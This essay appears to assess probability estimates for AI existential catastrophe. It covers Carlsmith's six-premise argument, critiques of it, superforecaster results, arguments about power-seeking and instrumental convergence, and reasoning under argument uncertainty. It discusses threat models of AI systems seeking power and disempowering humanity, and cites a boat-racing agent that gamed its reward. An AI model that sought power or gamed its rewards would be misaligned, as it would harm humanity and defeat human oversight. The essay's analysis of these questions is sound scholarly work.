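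He objects to Carlsmith's number because somebody who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards one half on every premise. Six halves multiply to 1.6% and three halves to 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. This is suggestive, but many sets of six probabilities multiply to about 5% (six at 61%, for instance), and they can come from careful thought as well as from a habit of sounding moderate. It is also not obvious that a person with no opinion should end up with the product of the halves. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, treats the four ways of surviving described by Cappelen and colleagues as layers of protection. He argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone indifferent between the possibilities should give doom a higher probability than first seems right.

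Soares's more interesting objection concerns which outcome gets the long list of requirements. In Carlsmith's argument six things must go wrong for humanity to lose, so any one of them going right is enough for survival. The positively worded versions keep that structure, and Soares therefore thought they did nothing to meet his criticism. He offered a list of requirements for survival instead: at least 20 years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent. A moderate-sounding person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares said these were not his own numbers.)

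Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether humanity needs all three. If it might survive without one of them, the calculation has to include that chance. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving whenever at least one requirement fails. Then its overall probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%. To reach the 95% that Carlsmith's 5% implies, the 50% would have to be about 94%. So somebody who accepts both the moderate-sounding numbers and the 5% must believe that humanity would very probably survive even with too little time, a hard problem, or a careless research culture. It is useful to know that one's view implies this, and Carlsmith's six premises don't make this clear.

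Lifland's objection is similar. He compared the problem to a board game, in which good players look for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, a winning position would be one where no developer anywhere is going to deploy a system that takes power. Readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to ask whether one system or group of systems will do harm, and can forget how many developers would have to avoid deploying such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all of them did would be about 36%. Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a winning position, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended.

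Neither way of dividing the question is the correct one. As Carlsmith said, some arguments do need many separate things to be true, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. But the probabilities of doom and survival must add up to 1, so a forecaster who has estimated each separately can check whether the two estimates do.

Soares also thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do $1 trillion of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and was considering raising his probability for premise 5. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his overall probability was now above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. If only premise 5 had changed, its probability would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%.

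### The superforecasters' two totals

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report. They worked alone in September 2022. Afterwards they could debate with one another and with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could make a final forecast in May 2023.

The superforecasters' final medians for the first three premises are higher than Carlsmith's and multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their estimates are lower on the later premises, above all premise 5, to which they gave 5% compared with his 40%. They also gave only 40% to premise 6, which Carlsmith considered largely a question of ethics. If they had agreed with him on premise 6, their product would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the gap comes from disagreement about what AI systems will do and whether people can stop them.

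The superforecasters' median total was 1%, five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises. A median of totals need not equal a product of medians, even if nobody makes a mistake, so the gap doesn't establish that they committed the multiple-stage fallacy or that the direct estimate shows what they really believed. Suppose Ann gives two premises 90% and 30%, Bob gives them 30% and 90%, and Cat gives them 30% and 30%. The median for each premise is 30%, and the medians multiply to 9%. But Ann's and Bob's totals are both 27%, so the median total is 27%.

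In the first round, the gap was in the opposite direction. The medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%, while the median total was 0.3%. That result would be unlikely if multiplying the premises consistently tended to give too low a number.

Individual forecasters' answers are better evidence. In the first round, most forecasters' totals were close to the product of their own premise probabilities. But one forecaster gave probabilities that multiply to 0.4% and a total of 15%, and another gave probabilities that multiply to 0.007% and a total of 5%. Something went wrong in these two cases, but the forecasters could have misread a premise, or included catastrophes that bypass one, as easily as they could have failed to condition on the earlier stages.

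On a separate question, the group gave a 6% chance that loss of control over artificial general intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming that such AI exists by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that it would exist by then. The product is 2.4%, which is compatible with the 1% estimate for 2070 because it covers another 130 years in which a catastrophe could occur.

### Distributions instead of single numbers

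The health economist Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, thought the usual estimates were too high. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions resembled Carlsmith's premises, but Bates assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence and set no 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, while the respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%.

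Bates then recombined the same answers using a method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans see no aliens. The method takes one respondent's answer for the first step, possibly another's for the second, and so on, multiplies them together, and repeats this many times. More than half of the resulting products were below 3%. Bates's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%.

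A small example shows where the low number comes from. Suppose there are three premises, and for each of them the true probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. There are eight combinations:

| Premises at 80% | Combinations | Chance that all three premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 51.2% |
| Two | 3 | 12.8% |
| One | 3 | 3.2% |
| None | 1 | 0.8% |

In half of the combinations the risk is 3.2% or less. Bates is right that the results bunch near the bottom, with a few very high ones, because one low number is enough to make a product low. But a person who doesn't know which combination is the real one should average over all eight. The average is 12.5%, which is what she would get by assigning each premise 50% and multiplying, so replacing single numbers with distributions has not lowered the risk.

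Bates got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the example, it lowers the result from 12.5% to about 7%. There is a case for using it to pool forecasts from several people, but if each combination is a way the world might be, it doesn't give the chance that the event will happen. The ordinary average of Bates's samples was 9.6%.

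Mixing the respondents' answers also assumes that the premises vary independently. If a single fact in the example determines whether all three premises are at 80% or all are at 20%, the average risk is 26%, about double the figure for independent premises. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average similarly rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates accepted that correlation was the most likely source of a critical flaw, but thought an error of this size was tolerable when people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more.

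Bates's practical advice still holds. If the risk is either very low or very high depending on a few facts, such as how hard it is to make AI systems safe, then research that settles those facts is worth more than further averaging.

### Weak premises doing strong work

A reader can also go wrong by giving a high probability to one claim and then using that probability for a stronger claim that sounds similar. Thorstad thinks this happens with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He separates three versions. In the first, certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. In the second, a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. In the third, they are likely to pursue them so far that they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. The first version is easy to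 accept, but an argument for disaster needs something like the third.

The word "misaligned" can shift in meaning in the same way. Thorstad notes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Nearly everyone would agree that developers will build some systems that are misaligned in that sense, but this is almost no evidence about systems that would trade away human control. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, similarly found many cases of AI systems satisfying the letter of a goal and missing its point, but none that had been catastrophic. In one case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. As of October 2023, she knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking, though she thought the conceptual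 arguments for it were strong.

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed mathematically that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and its values are assigned at random. Its favourite will be one of the other two states two times in three. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If there are 98 such states and two others, the same counting puts the agent's favourite in Dreamland 98 times in 100. If that is a good prediction, the danger has an easy fix. If it is a bad one, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are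 all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour.

Thorstad's case is less complete against the informal version of the argument. Carlsmith makes the steps from some power-seeking to total disempowerment explicit, giving 65% to the trillion dollars of damage and 40% to the step from there to disempowerment. His premises also need less than Thorstad's third version, because they require only that *some* deployed systems seek power and that the effects add up, possibly across many systems that each seek a limited amount. Thorstad's objection works better against the size of Carlsmith's numbers than against the form of the argument, because a reader persuaded only that power is useful has no grounds yet for putting 65% on premise 4.

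The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related charge about the word "intelligence". They say the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control relies on general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching whatever goals one has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

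Carlsmith's version mostly avoids this. He defines his systems by what they can do, and invites readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. His argument requires only that some of the systems people actually build have bad goals, not that every goal be compatible with every level of ability. He doubts that reflection would fix those goals, since an AI system designed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter, even once it has learned what people mean by "good".

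Thorstad offers some evidence on the other side. He asked GPT-4o, a model he called far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, for sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that follows its instructions literally even when the result is absurd. The answer is weaker evidence about how a system would act if it had a real chance to gain power.

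### Which premises recent progress bears on

The AI progress of 2025 and 2026 affects premises 1 and 2 most directly. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long software tasks, so there is much less reason for Carlsmith's 35% doubt that anyone could build such systems by 2070. His 20% doubt about incentives came mainly from the possibility that specialised tools without agency would do most of the work, and the demand for agents is evidence against that.

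A reader who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps the other numbers gets 9.9% from Carlsmith's figures, almost double his original total. She gets 0.3% from the superforecasters' figures, because nearly all their doubts were about the later premises.

She should not keep the other numbers, though. Carlsmith put premise 3 no higher than 40% partly because researchers had 50 years to work on the problem, and that reason is much weaker if the systems arrive decades earlier. Soares likewise said he would give humanity much better odds if such AI came after 2070. On the other hand, how well current models understand moral reasons is some evidence that premise 3 is less likely than it looked in 2021. Premises 5 and 6 still rest almost entirely on argument.

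In October 2023, Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' low estimates made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, though their written arguments had not changed his mind much. He did not give a revised probability. He restated the six premises in 2025, and Thorstad works from that version.

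## The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Carlsmith got his 5% by multiplying the probabilities he gave six premises. This calculation assumes that he chose the right premises and made no serious mistake in judging them. A reader who agrees with all six probabilities may still suspect a mistake somewhere. If so, 5% is her probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that there is no such mistake.

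Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. They had in mind scientific reports that give a tiny probability to an enormous disaster. They call an argument sound if it has no serious flaws, which is a looser use of the word than the logician's. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the rule is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

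A report gives its readers only the first of these numbers. They also need the chance that the argument is sound and the chance of catastrophe if it isn't. We can call the last number the "fallback", because readers fall back on it when the argument fails. The chance of a flaw, P(not A), is argument uncertainty, though many writers call it model uncertainty.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

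Suppose experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion in a report that looks very solid. Ord and colleagues give the report a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw and, if the report is flawed, give the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance. A thousandth of a thousandth is a millionth, so the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure.

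Suppose there are a billion risks, each with a report like this one. A million of the reports are flawed, and a thousand of the risks they cover end in catastrophe. The other 999 million reports are sound, and about one of the risks they cover ends in catastrophe. So if a catastrophe happens, the odds are about a thousand to one that the report on it was flawed.

If the experts' argument is flawed, practically any estimate that replaces their figure of one in a billion will be higher, because there is almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a mistake could just as easily make a figure too high as too low. For moderate probabilities, a small chance of a flaw hardly matters, and a risk of 10% stays at about 10%.

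They also applied the rule to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often careful people make mistakes

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Somebody working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model applies that theory to this asteroid, with its measured position, speed and mass, and includes decisions such as whether to ignore the pull of other planets. The calculations then work out what the model implies. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest, the chance that the argument is sound is

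P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

With invented values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99, this comes to 0.93, which leaves a 7% chance of a flaw.

All three kinds of failure have happened to competent people. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity also heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

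Statistics on error rates are patchy. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong roughly 1 to 2% of the time when giving drugs.

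Papers with flaws that nobody noticed don't get retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum. The 11% is surely too high, since a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion. The rate of errors that do overturn a conclusion lies somewhere between the two, and it could well be higher for arguments about events with no precedent than for medical papers. An error rate of one in a thousand looks optimistic for almost any long argument.

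### The colliders

Their main case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. From this they estimated that the risk was below about two in a billion per year of operation.

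The argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody survives to observe a destroyed planet. When they corrected for this, the risk came out below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports a high rate of flaws in such arguments, but also a low risk when an argument is flawed, since the danger turned out to be no greater.

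Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, and known physics suggests that black holes that couldn't evaporate couldn't do that either. Third, even if they could, cosmic rays would have made such black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, and those stars would have died long before reaching their observed ages.

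Ord and colleagues admired this layered approach because an independent second argument reduces the chance that both arguments fail, but they still thought it insufficient. Suppose society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster has to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw in the main argument is one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given such a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

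This criticism of the physicists may be too harsh. For the Earth to be destroyed, the collider has to make black holes, the holes have to last, and they have to grow quickly. A mistake in the calculation about white dwarfs would not make any of these likely. But the physicists' own confidence is hard to defend as an overall probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they never published odds, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>. That can only be the probability if all the physics is right. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that would be expected whether the probability was one in ten million or 10<sup>-40</sup>.

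Some readers worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The collider is different because people had described a way it might cause a disaster.

### Inside and outside an argument

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes the same point with an election example, in which a model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and a reader knows nothing else about the race. The chance that somebody made a programming error or published the candidates' numbers the wrong way round is much greater than one in a billion, so the reader's confidence should be well below the model's figure. Alexander calls the model's figure the confidence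 inside the argument and the reader's the confidence outside it.

He also explains that if the reader would have given the incumbent a 50% chance without the model, a flaw in the model should move her estimate back towards 50%. If a hallucinating man reported that an angel gave the incumbent the same 999,999,999 in a billion chance, nobody would accept the number on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

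A 2016 election forecast shows the problem on a smaller scale. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, the Princeton Election Consortium defended a 98 to 99% chance that Hillary Clinton would win the presidency, while FiveThirtyEight gave her 60 to 70%. The Consortium conceded in the same post that a more conservative assumption would lower its figure to about 95%, and that probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate. Clinton's loss alone can't refute a 98% forecast, but a small change in one assumption had more than doubled her estimated chance of losing, which suggests that the 98% figure didn't account for the chance that the model was wrong.

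Alexander's rule also limits how much a single argument can change a reader's beliefs. If she is 99% sure that an argument against some danger is sound, it can lower her probability of the danger by a factor of about 100 at most, because her original probability still applies in the remaining 1% of cases. This limit holds even when the danger would be impossible if the argument were sound. Alexander had seen people use cosmic rays to put the chance of a collider disaster at one in 10<sup>25</sup>. Their simple version of the argument had a gap, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth while one made in a collider might not. Giddings and Mangano needed the evidence from white dwarfs to close this gap.

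### The same step applied to an argument for doom

Ord and colleagues note that the situation is symmetrical, so when an argument makes an event almost certain, the chance of a flaw lowers the event's probability. Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe is 90% likely if a particular argument is sound and 5% likely if it isn't. If she gives the argument an even chance of being sound, her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 47.5%.

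The table shows what happens with other values. The argument still implies 90% if it is sound.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 0.1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 20% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 81.5% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 55% | 70% |
| 10% | 9% | 13.5% | 27% | 54% |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 21% | 50% |

If the argument has an even chance of being sound, raising the fallback from 5% to 50% raises the answer from 47.5% to 70%. Lowering the fallback below 5% hardly helps a sceptic, because half of 90% is still 45%. To reach a credence of 5%, she must give the argument less than a 6% chance of being sound, even with a fallback of zero. She therefore has to think that the argument almost certainly contains a mistake, not just that it could, and then her answer depends heavily on the fallback. Across the fallbacks in the table, it ranges from 9% to 54%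 at a 10% chance of soundness, and from 1% to 50% at a 1% chance.

What she should believe if the argument is flawed also depends on which flaw she has in mind. If the argument fails because a word changes its meaning halfway through, she has learned nothing about AI and should return to whatever she believed before. If it fails because harmless systems turn out to be easy to build, her estimate of the risk should fall below where it started. A flaw can also mean that the risk is higher, for example if the argument overlooked a second route to disaster.

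### Where the fallback comes from

For most risks of this kind nobody has a measured frequency to use. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without any large set of trials behind them. It argues that people who have to make a decision anyway must work with imprecise and contested expert judgments. (Adopting the experts' own credences as the fallback is a form of deference, with problems of its own.)

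Many people turn to a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that resemble the new one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of one in n + 2 after n failures, so Trump's chance was one in eight after six similar candidates had failed. The result depends greatly on which cases are in the set. The rule gives AI about a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity if it belongs with a thousand earlier technologies, none of which did so, but a 25% chance if it belongs only with the technologies that could plausibly kill nearly everyone and there have been two of those (say, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens).

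Comparing AI instead to a new dominant species would give a high fallback probability. When modern humans spread across the world, the Neanderthals and the other human species died out, and the remaining great apes now survive largely where people let them. But the comparison assumes that AI systems will be more capable than people and will pursue goals of their own, which is much of what the argument for doom is supposed to establish. The fallback applies if that argument fails, so it shouldn't rely on the same claims.

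The thousand harmless technologies are also weaker evidence than they look, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. Anyone who counts past threats to humanity's survival will find that none caused extinction, because otherwise nobody would be left to count them. The count is more informative about disasters that leave survivors, but some technologies have caused those.

### Failed warnings

Another popular reference class is false alarms. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a social media thread whose argument was roughly that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. He compares this to arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish.

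Alexander tries several ways of rescuing the argument. It might be a reminder that confident people can be wrong, but that only refutes someone who is 100% certain of disaster, and few people are. It might be meant to evoke a long list of needless panics, but there is also a long list of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Failed warnings could provide a fallback only if someone showed that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he doesn't think anyone has.

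A single example also tells a reader very little if the speaker went looking for it. Someone who wants to show that fears are overblown will find a case like coffee whether most fears are overblown or only a few, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A random sample of past warnings would be worth more. (Coffee is an odd choice in any case. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and to some extent they did.)

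Alexander admits his own side does the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible, but it too is just one case of somebody being wrong.

### A very low starting point

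The philosopher William MacAskill argued for a much lower starting probability in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and then in a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020). He questions the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them first.

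MacAskill bases his prior on treating oneself as a random member of the whole population. For example, before looking at any evidence, a person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there. If a hundred trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could come anywhere near ten million.

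MacAskill also thinks the claim that we live at the most important moment in history is "fishy", which is different from being improbable. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but a person who deals a jumbled sequence should believe what she sees. If she deals all four suits in perfect order, she should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Someone who concludes that he lives at the most important moment in history should likewise suspect his reasoning, especially since people in many earlier periods had grounds for thinking the same. In the post, MacAskill guesses that evidence this impressive would turn up about 1% of the time even in an unimportant period. That makes the likelihood ratio about 100, enough to raise a prior of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said that it felt "very made-up and very unstable".

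Toby Ord replied under the post that the conclusion depended almost entirely on the prior, and that the prior was wrong. Early centuries should get more of the probability, because no later century can be the decisive one if humanity dies out or one set of values takes permanent control. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so Laplace's rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figure to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different starting assumption.

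MacAskill objected that, by Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live should have thought it 50% likely that she would be the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. He also objected that if only three people ever live, the rule gives them chances of being the most influential that add up to three quarters, although one of them must be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people will follow. A commenter added that a prior like MacAskill's would have made it absurdly unlikely that humanity's first million years would include agriculture and a trip to the Moon. Another replied that events that happen for the first time may well cluster early in history even if record highs don't. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2023) criticises both MacAskill's definition of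 influence and his arguments.

Ord seems to be right about one part of this exchange. His formula was meant for numbers like a prior of one in a hundred million. A reader who thinks MacAskill's way of setting the prior is probably right, but gives Ord's a 10% chance, should use a prior of about 0.5%, which is half a million times higher. MacAskill accepted that uncertainty about how to set the prior would have this effect.

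Another problem with using MacAskill's number as a fallback for an AI catastrophe is that it is the probability of a different claim. If humanity dies out this century, there will be no astronomical number of people, and his claim is false. His prior is therefore compatible with a high chance of extinction. It counts against the more specific combination of believing that disaster is likely unless people act now and that a vast future will follow if they succeed. Many who worry about AI believe both, but a reader who finds the combination suspicious can give up the belief in a vast future and still think disaster is likely.

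### Limiting the pull of any one argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, often told people that he saw no problem with their reasoning but wasn't placing much weight on it. He explains why in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking builds one model of the world, puts a best guess into each part of it, and accepts the result. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits the weight of each according to how robust it is, by which he means roughly that more information and thought wouldn't change it.

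A donor might have to choose between a charity that vaccinates children and one that funds research to help people settle space. A sequence thinker may discount the space charity by 95% because its numbers are speculative, and by further large amounts for other doubts, and still prefer it because the imagined benefit is so large. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one weak point in favour of the space charity. Karnofsky thinks an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another should get no more weight than if the claimed factor were 10.

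His reasons are mostly practical. One misjudged or missing step can ruin a long calculation, and a guessed discount may be no better than the calculation it is supposed to correct. He asks readers to imagine being drunk and thinking of an ingenious argument for jumping from a height. A drunk person can't trust himself to choose the right discount, so he is safer with a firm rule against doing strange things because of clever arguments.

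Karnofsky's view is about decisions. He says that cluster thinking does not turn speculative probabilities into very low ones, so a person can follow his advice without settling what she believes about AI. The nearest equivalent for belief is Alexander's limit on how much one argument can change a reader's beliefs. Alexander's reader can work out that limit, but Karnofsky's cluster thinker sets it by judgment and often can't explain how.

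In Karnofsky's view, someone who hears "I'm not placing much weight on it" can still try to change his mind by making the argument more robust or finding different arguments for the same conclusion. This fits the formula. If two independent arguments for doom each have a 50% chance of being sound, there is a 25% chance that both fail. Assuming that one sound argument is enough for the 90%, the reader with a 5% fallback goes from 47.5% to about 69%. In practice, arguments about AI often share premises, so a second one usually adds less than this.

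He also admits that he resisted several ideas he later came to think extremely important, including other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks. He had taken these views for naive chains of logic, but later found that their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he knew, so he had misjudged how flawed the arguments were.

### Whether "I might be wrong" dilutes everything

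If the chance of a mistake can lower a 90% probability, a determined sceptic could seemingly use it against any conclusion. The blogger komponisto objected to this in *Advancing Certainty* (2010), arguing that a belief about the chance that one's model is wrong needs reasons, like any other belief. Past scientific errors are not reason enough. We know what Kelvin missed, and someone who has corrected for it is no longer in his position.

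A commenter answered him with experiments in which people who said they were 99% sure were surprised about 40% of the time. But komponisto asked whether physicists should raise the probability that a marble statue will wave its arm to something like 1% because of such surveys. Clearly they shouldn't. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who saw a statue wave ought to suspect an elaborate prank, and put the chance of such a prank at perhaps one in a million. By the same formula, the possibility of a prank raises the probability of *seeing* a statue wave far above what physics alone would give, but still leaves it far below 1%.

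Doubt about an argument moves a person towards her fallback and never past it. Her fallback is the probability she would assign if the argument were flawed, and if she has no reason for it to differ from the argument's conclusion, the doubt doesn't move her at all. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and its owner thinks there is a 1% chance that she has misunderstood how the lottery works. That doubt gives her no reason to raise her estimate, because a misunderstanding is no more likely to favour her ticket than anyone else's, so her fallback is also about one in 100 million.

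The allowance for error also has to apply to both sides. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk from AI at 0.1%, is 90% sure that it is sound, and would fall back on 5% if it is not. Her overall figure should be about 0.6%, about six times what her argument gives. With the same confidence and fallback, someone whose argument puts the risk at 90% should come down only to 81.5%. Someone who applies "I might be wrong" only to the second argument is choosing her doubts to suit her conclusion.

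A reader can also count the same doubt twice. If she arrives at 47.5%, still feels uneasy, and halves her trust again, she gets 26%, and by repeating this she can get as close to her fallback as she likes. She needs a new reason for each further discount. Doubts about premises can be counted twice too. If she gives each of the four premises about AI a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, the product is 0.41, which already accounts for the chance that any premise is false. If she then discounts it because "one of the premises may be wrong", she counts that chance twice. Argument uncertainty should cover only what the four numbers leave out, such as an ambiguous word, a missing route to disaster, or a mistake in how she arrived at 0.8.

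## Rejecting a premise because the conclusion seems false

A reader may doubt an argument because a premise looks weak, because a calculation may contain a mistake, or because the conclusion seems false. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. So a reader who is more confident that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true has reason to doubt the premises, even if each one looks plausible.

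### Moore's reply to the sceptic

The best-known example is a reply to scepticism that philosophers usually credit to G. E. Moore. In a modern version, the sceptic argues that if you don't know that you are not a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine, then you don't know that you have a hand. The sceptic then claims that you don't know that you are not such a brain, and concludes that you don't know that you have a hand. Someone who replies in Moore's way accepts the first premise but rejects the second, arguing that you do know that you have a hand, so you must also know that you are not a brain in a vat.

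Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, mentions a dispute over whether Moore argued this way. But Moore did compare how sure he was of each side when he answered a sceptical argument of Bertrand Russell's. He said he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any of Russell's assumptions.

Modus ponens is the form "if A then B; A; so B", and modus tollens is "if A then B; not B; so not A". The sceptic and Moore both accept the "if" but disagree about A and B, so logic can't settle which of them is right. Williamson thinks this is a serious problem for philosophy, because a bystander with no opinion learns only that the two sides disagree. She needs a justification for one side that doesn't assume that side is right. Mathematicians have such justifications because they prove theorems from axioms they all accept, so simply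 denying a theorem is not an effective reply.

### Reversal in numbers

Suppose a neighbour tells a homeowner that the river will rise above four metres this winter, that the flood wall cannot hold back water that high, and that any water that gets past the wall will reach her house. If all three claims are true, her house will flood. Each claim on its own seems 90% likely to her. But before she heard the argument, she gave a flood this winter a 1% chance, because the house has stood for a hundred years without one.

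If these four judgments rest on separate evidence, the three claims are all true in 72,900 of 100,000 possible winters. Before she noticed that the argument was valid, she expected a flood in 1% of those winters, or 729, and no flood in the other 72,171. Now she sees that those 72,171 winters are impossible, which leaves 27,829. The house floods in 1,000 of these, so her credence in a flood should be 3.6%. Each claim is true in 17,829 of them, so her credence in each should fall from 90% to 64%.

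The rule behind this is short:

new odds on the conclusion = old odds ÷ P(at least one premise is false).

Here the chance that at least one premise is false was 27.1%, so the argument multiplies the odds of a flood by about 3.7. The result depends on the starting probabilities.

| Each premise, before | Conclusion, before | Each premise, after | Conclusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 64% | 3.6% |
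| 90% | 10% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 50% | 84% | 79% |
| 99% | 1% | 75% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 92% | 77% |

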